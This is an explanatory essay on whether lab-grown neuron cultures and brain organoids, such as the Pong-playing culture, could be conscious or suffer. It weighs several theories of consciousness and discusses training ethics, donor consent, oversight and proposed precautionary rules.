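Nobody has a test for whether cultured neurons have experiences, so researchers use theories of consciousness developed for human brains. Montoya and Montoya (2023), in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, applied several of these theories to the Pong culture and concluded that it could be conscious only under integrated information theory.

Under **integrated information theory**, any complex of parts whose measure of integration, Φ, is above zero has some experience, unless it belongs to a larger complex with a higher Φ. A toy example has two pairs of cells. Each cell is either on or off, and all four combinations in a pair are equally likely at the start. The cells in one pair copy each other's last state, while those in the other pair copy their own. The table shows how many bits of information the present state carries about the previous one.

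| Pair | Both cells together | Each cell alone, added up | Extra from the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2 | 0 + 0 | 2 |
| Each copies itself | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 |

Only the first pair is integrated, because looking at its cells separately loses all the information.

Montoya and Montoya infer from the Pong culture's firing rates and responses that its Φ is above zero and probably high. But averaged over the starting states, every cell in both toy pairs is on half the time, so firing rates don't distinguish the pairs. Φ in the culture probably isn't zero, since its neurons excite one another, but its size is harder to establish. A full calculation has to consider different ways of dividing the system, and n elements can form two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways. That is about 537 million ways for 30 recording channels, and a number with about 60,000 digits for 200,000 neurons.

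An organoid might score higher because it has richer connections in three dimensions, but the same difficulty applies. We could also conclude very little about welfare from a score above zero. Birch points out that the full theory implies some form of experience in kidney and heart organoids too, and that its proponents have not yet explained what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* separates bare experience from experience that feels good or bad. If welfare consists only of experience that feels good or bad, a system with only bare experience has no welfare to protect.

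**Global workspace theory** requires a shared workspace that can broadcast information to specialised systems, such as those for perception, memory and movement. A flat culture has no such systems. The Pong software treated some electrodes as sensory and others as motor, but the cells above them were the same mixture. Montoya and Montoya suggest that tracking the ball might count as minimal attention. But attention normally means selecting one thing over another, and the culture had only one ball to track. A burst of activity that sweeps through the network reaches every part of it, but doesn't give each part a message it can use in its own way.

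An organoid would need regions that do different jobs and compete for access to the workspace. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, think the widespread signalling in current organoids is a step towards this, though they limit their argument to assembloids and organoids with several regions. One could test this claim by sending different signals to one region and checking whether the other regions respond differently to each, instead of just becoming more active.

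**Recurrent processing theory**, which comes from Victor Lamme's work on vision, holds that signals first pass forward through the visual system without producing experience. Experience arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and this exchange binds features such as colour and shape into one percept. Montoya and Montoya find little recurrent processing in the Pong culture because it has no layers or distinct areas. They seem to underestimate how many loops a randomly wired network has, since bursts depend on cells exciting one another.

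The culture may lack loops that improve a representation. In Ciampi and colleagues' mouse cultures, digits became harder to recognise once signals had time to travel around the network. If the network had been building a percept, they should have become easier to recognise. Those cultures had no training with feedback, so the result might not apply to every culture, but researchers could make the same measurement in a layered organoid.

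### Organoid rhythms and premature babies

Organoids grown for many months produce electrical rhythms. *‘Consciousnessoids’* (Lavazza, 2021) reports that at ten months the network development of cortical organoids resembles the EEG patterns of some preterm babies. EEG records the combined activity of many neurons through electrodes on the scalp. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* describes organoid activity at six months that resembles that of a fetus in mid to late development. It also describes organoids that have light-sensitive cells and respond to light.

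These results suggest that some parts of brain development can proceed outside a body, but they are much weaker evidence of experience. A preterm baby's EEG alternates between bursts and quiet periods, but so does the activity of scattered rat neurons that have never been part of an organised brain. Similar burst timing in organoids and preterm babies may show only that both networks are young. Organoids also produce slow delta waves, but in people these are most prominent during deep sleep, when experience is often absent. It is also uncertain what very premature babies experience, so even a perfect match with their EEG would not establish whether organoids experience anything.

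A more direct approach is to disturb the tissue and study its response, as doctors can do with the perturbational complexity index. They apply a magnetic pulse to the brain, record the response across the cortex and measure how much the recording can be compressed. If the whole cortex responds in the same way, the recording compresses easily and the score is low. A high score requires a response that is both widespread and varied. The index has distinguished awake people from those under anaesthesia, and it doesn't require the patient to move or speak.

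Milford and colleagues doubt that the Pong culture's network is large enough to score highly on the index. They also say nobody would know how to interpret the score, since even human infants score differently from adults. Researchers could calibrate the index on adults because adults, unlike a culture, can usually say afterwards whether they were conscious. In Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?*, Anil Seth says that confidence in any verdict depends largely on the theory one already accepts.

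### Islands of awareness

In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", conscious systems whose experience receives nothing from the outside world or a body and has no effect on either. Nobody could discover one by watching its behaviour. An organoid with no connection to a machine is one candidate.

Another case is a disconnected half of a human brain. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with a hemispherotomy, which cuts nearly all the connections of the damaged hemisphere but leaves much of it in place. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) reports that a network of regions usually active during rest and daydreaming remains active there. But *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025) reports that the isolated cortex produces slow waves like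 those of sleep even while the patient is awake. The operation also cuts the cortex off from the brainstem, which normally keeps it awake, so intact networks may not be enough for consciousness without that input.

Even if an isolated hemisphere were conscious, that would not show that an organoid could be, because the hemisphere developed inside a person who saw, moved and felt. The comparison with dreams has a similar weakness, because dreamers have usually had years of sensory input. Some supporters of integrated information theory use that comparison to show that experience doesn't need current sensory input.

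Bayne has since argued against consciousness in most organoids. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, Croxford and Bayne (2024) argue partly that consciousness depends on having a body, though they accept a need for caution with certain types of organoid. A Pong culture is slightly different because it receives signals and affects a game. It therefore isn't an island, and the objection that organoids can't interact with anything doesn't apply to it, although controlling a paddle is still a poor substitute for having a body.

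### Training with unpleasant stimulation

New Atlas described the feedback given to cultured neurons in Pong as a reward and punishment scheme. In animal training, a punishment is usually something the animal dislikes. If a culture could dislike anything, the random pulses after a miss might be cruel.

Milford and colleagues argue that the Pong team should take this possibility seriously because of its own theory. Their argument combines the free energy principle with Mark Solms's account of feeling:

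1. The team says that cultures learn because they act to avoid unpredictable input.
2. In Solms's account, feelings tell an organism whether it is coping with uncertainty, and rising uncertainty feels bad.
3. The training deliberately exposes the culture to uncertainty whenever it fails.
4. If a future culture were complex enough to have feelings, this training could make it suffer.

They don't claim that the existing system is conscious. The argument also depends on its second step, which the free energy principle doesn't imply. A mathematical measure of surprise can rise in a program without anyone thinking that the program is bothered by it. If the pulses work by disrupting the network, the first step is wrong, because the culture isn't trying to avoid anything.

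The lack of pain receptors in brain tissue doesn't rule out suffering. *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* points out that suffering includes more than pain, and suggests that a conscious organoid might suffer from sensory deprivation. If so, leaving it unstimulated might be no better for it than stimulating it.

Laboratories could reduce the risk by choosing milder feedback where it works equally well. Shahaf and Marom's method, for example, adds no burst of random pulses after a wrong response. But the ordinary pulses continue until the culture succeeds, so a critic could still say the culture is being trained by relief from something unpleasant. Laboratories can't be sure which method is milder without a way to tell what a culture would find unpleasant.

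### Consent and oversight

Donors have a stake in this work whether or not the cells can feel. A laboratory can make neurons from one donor's stem-cell line for years. Someone who agreed to epilepsy research may not have expected the cells to play Doom or be used by paying customers in a data centre. Milford and colleagues note that bioethicists have raised questions about consent, ownership and who benefits from the discoveries.

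A consent form could include separate questions about commercial computing and medical research. It could also state whether the company may sell the cells, whether it will contact the donor about new uses, and what happens if the donor withdraws. Withdrawal would be hard to carry out once several laboratories had cells from the same line, so the form should explain the limits.

The rules on sentience are looser. The Pong experiments followed Australia's general codes for human and animal research, and Milford and colleagues criticise the paper's ethics statement for barely discussing the specific issues. Wood and colleagues report that the International Society for Stem Cell Research exempts brain organoids from some of its oversight procedures because there is "no biological evidence to suggest any issues of concern". The German National Academy of Sciences saw no immediate ethical or legal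 problem because it did not expect organoids to become conscious in the foreseeable future. Scientists called for worldwide oversight in 2025, when none existed, and no binding rule specifically about sentience in trained cultures appears to have followed by late 2026.

The lack of evidence that the society cites is a weaker reason than it sounds, because it counts strongly against consciousness only if we would expect to find evidence of it. A conscious organoid couldn't report its experience, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. The better reason for thinking that current organoids aren't conscious is that they lack features such as organised regions and a working brainstem.

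### How much caution?

Birch proposes a way to act without first agreeing on a theory of sentience. He calls a system a sentience candidate if at least one reasonable, evidence-based theory implies that it is sentient. The theories he considers reasonable range from those that require brain mechanisms found only in primates to those that require only the midbrain or something similar, as in insects. He excludes any theory that implies the spinal cord alone is sentient, because the evidence doesn't support it.

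He derives a "brainstem rule" from this, under which a neural organoid becomes a candidate if it has, or connects to, a functioning brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. He argues that people who disagree about the rest of the brain could still accept this rule. No flat culture comes close to qualifying, and current organoids don't qualify either. If a type of organoid did qualify, regulators could ban its creation, at least temporarily, or require an ethics committee to weigh each experiment's harms and benefits, as committees do for animal experiments.

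The rule gives laboratories something to check, but it could miss a conscious organoid without a brainstem. Birch points out that people agree brain-dead patients aren't sentient. But these patients have lost the function of the cortex as well as the brainstem, so they can't show what an active cortex could do with artificial stimulation in place of brainstem signals. The slow waves after hemispherotomy are more relevant, and they suggest that cortex without its usual input doesn't return to a waking state on its own.

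Wood and colleagues point out that heart organoids start to beat as they mature, and ask why brain organoids should develop other brain functions but not consciousness. They want to shift the burden of proof to those who doubt it. Their comparison assumes that consciousness, like a heartbeat, can arise in a small patch of tissue, but it may require an arrangement of brain regions that organoids fail to form. The argument is a good reason to keep checking as organoids improve, but it doesn't show that consciousness will appear.

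Nestor and Wilson fear that concern will lead to rules before there is anything to regulate. They cite Chile, which put "neurorights" in its constitution, and say that hasty legislation based on vague ideas may hold back neuroscience there. The Pong team has argued that a ban could be unethical because this research might help treat diseases. Birch partly agrees, because organoids could replace some experiments on animals that almost certainly suffer, and very strict rules would leave more of those animals in use. In an article from Stanford Law School, Hank Greely says he isn't worried yet, but notes that an assembloid could become as large as a mouse brain and that the law allows painful research on mice.

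This is a strong case against banning organoid research now, but a weaker one against reviewing experiments that combine complex tissue, long training and stimulation meant to discourage behaviour. Most disease research doesn't need all three, and delaying an experiment in which neurons play a video game wouldn't harm patients. But the line between medicine and computing isn't always clear. Kagan and colleagues say that a main reason for building the Pong system was to study how drugs and genetic changes affect working neurons. A committee would have to judge each experiment by what it does to the tissue and what it could teach us, whether a hospital or a computing company runs it.
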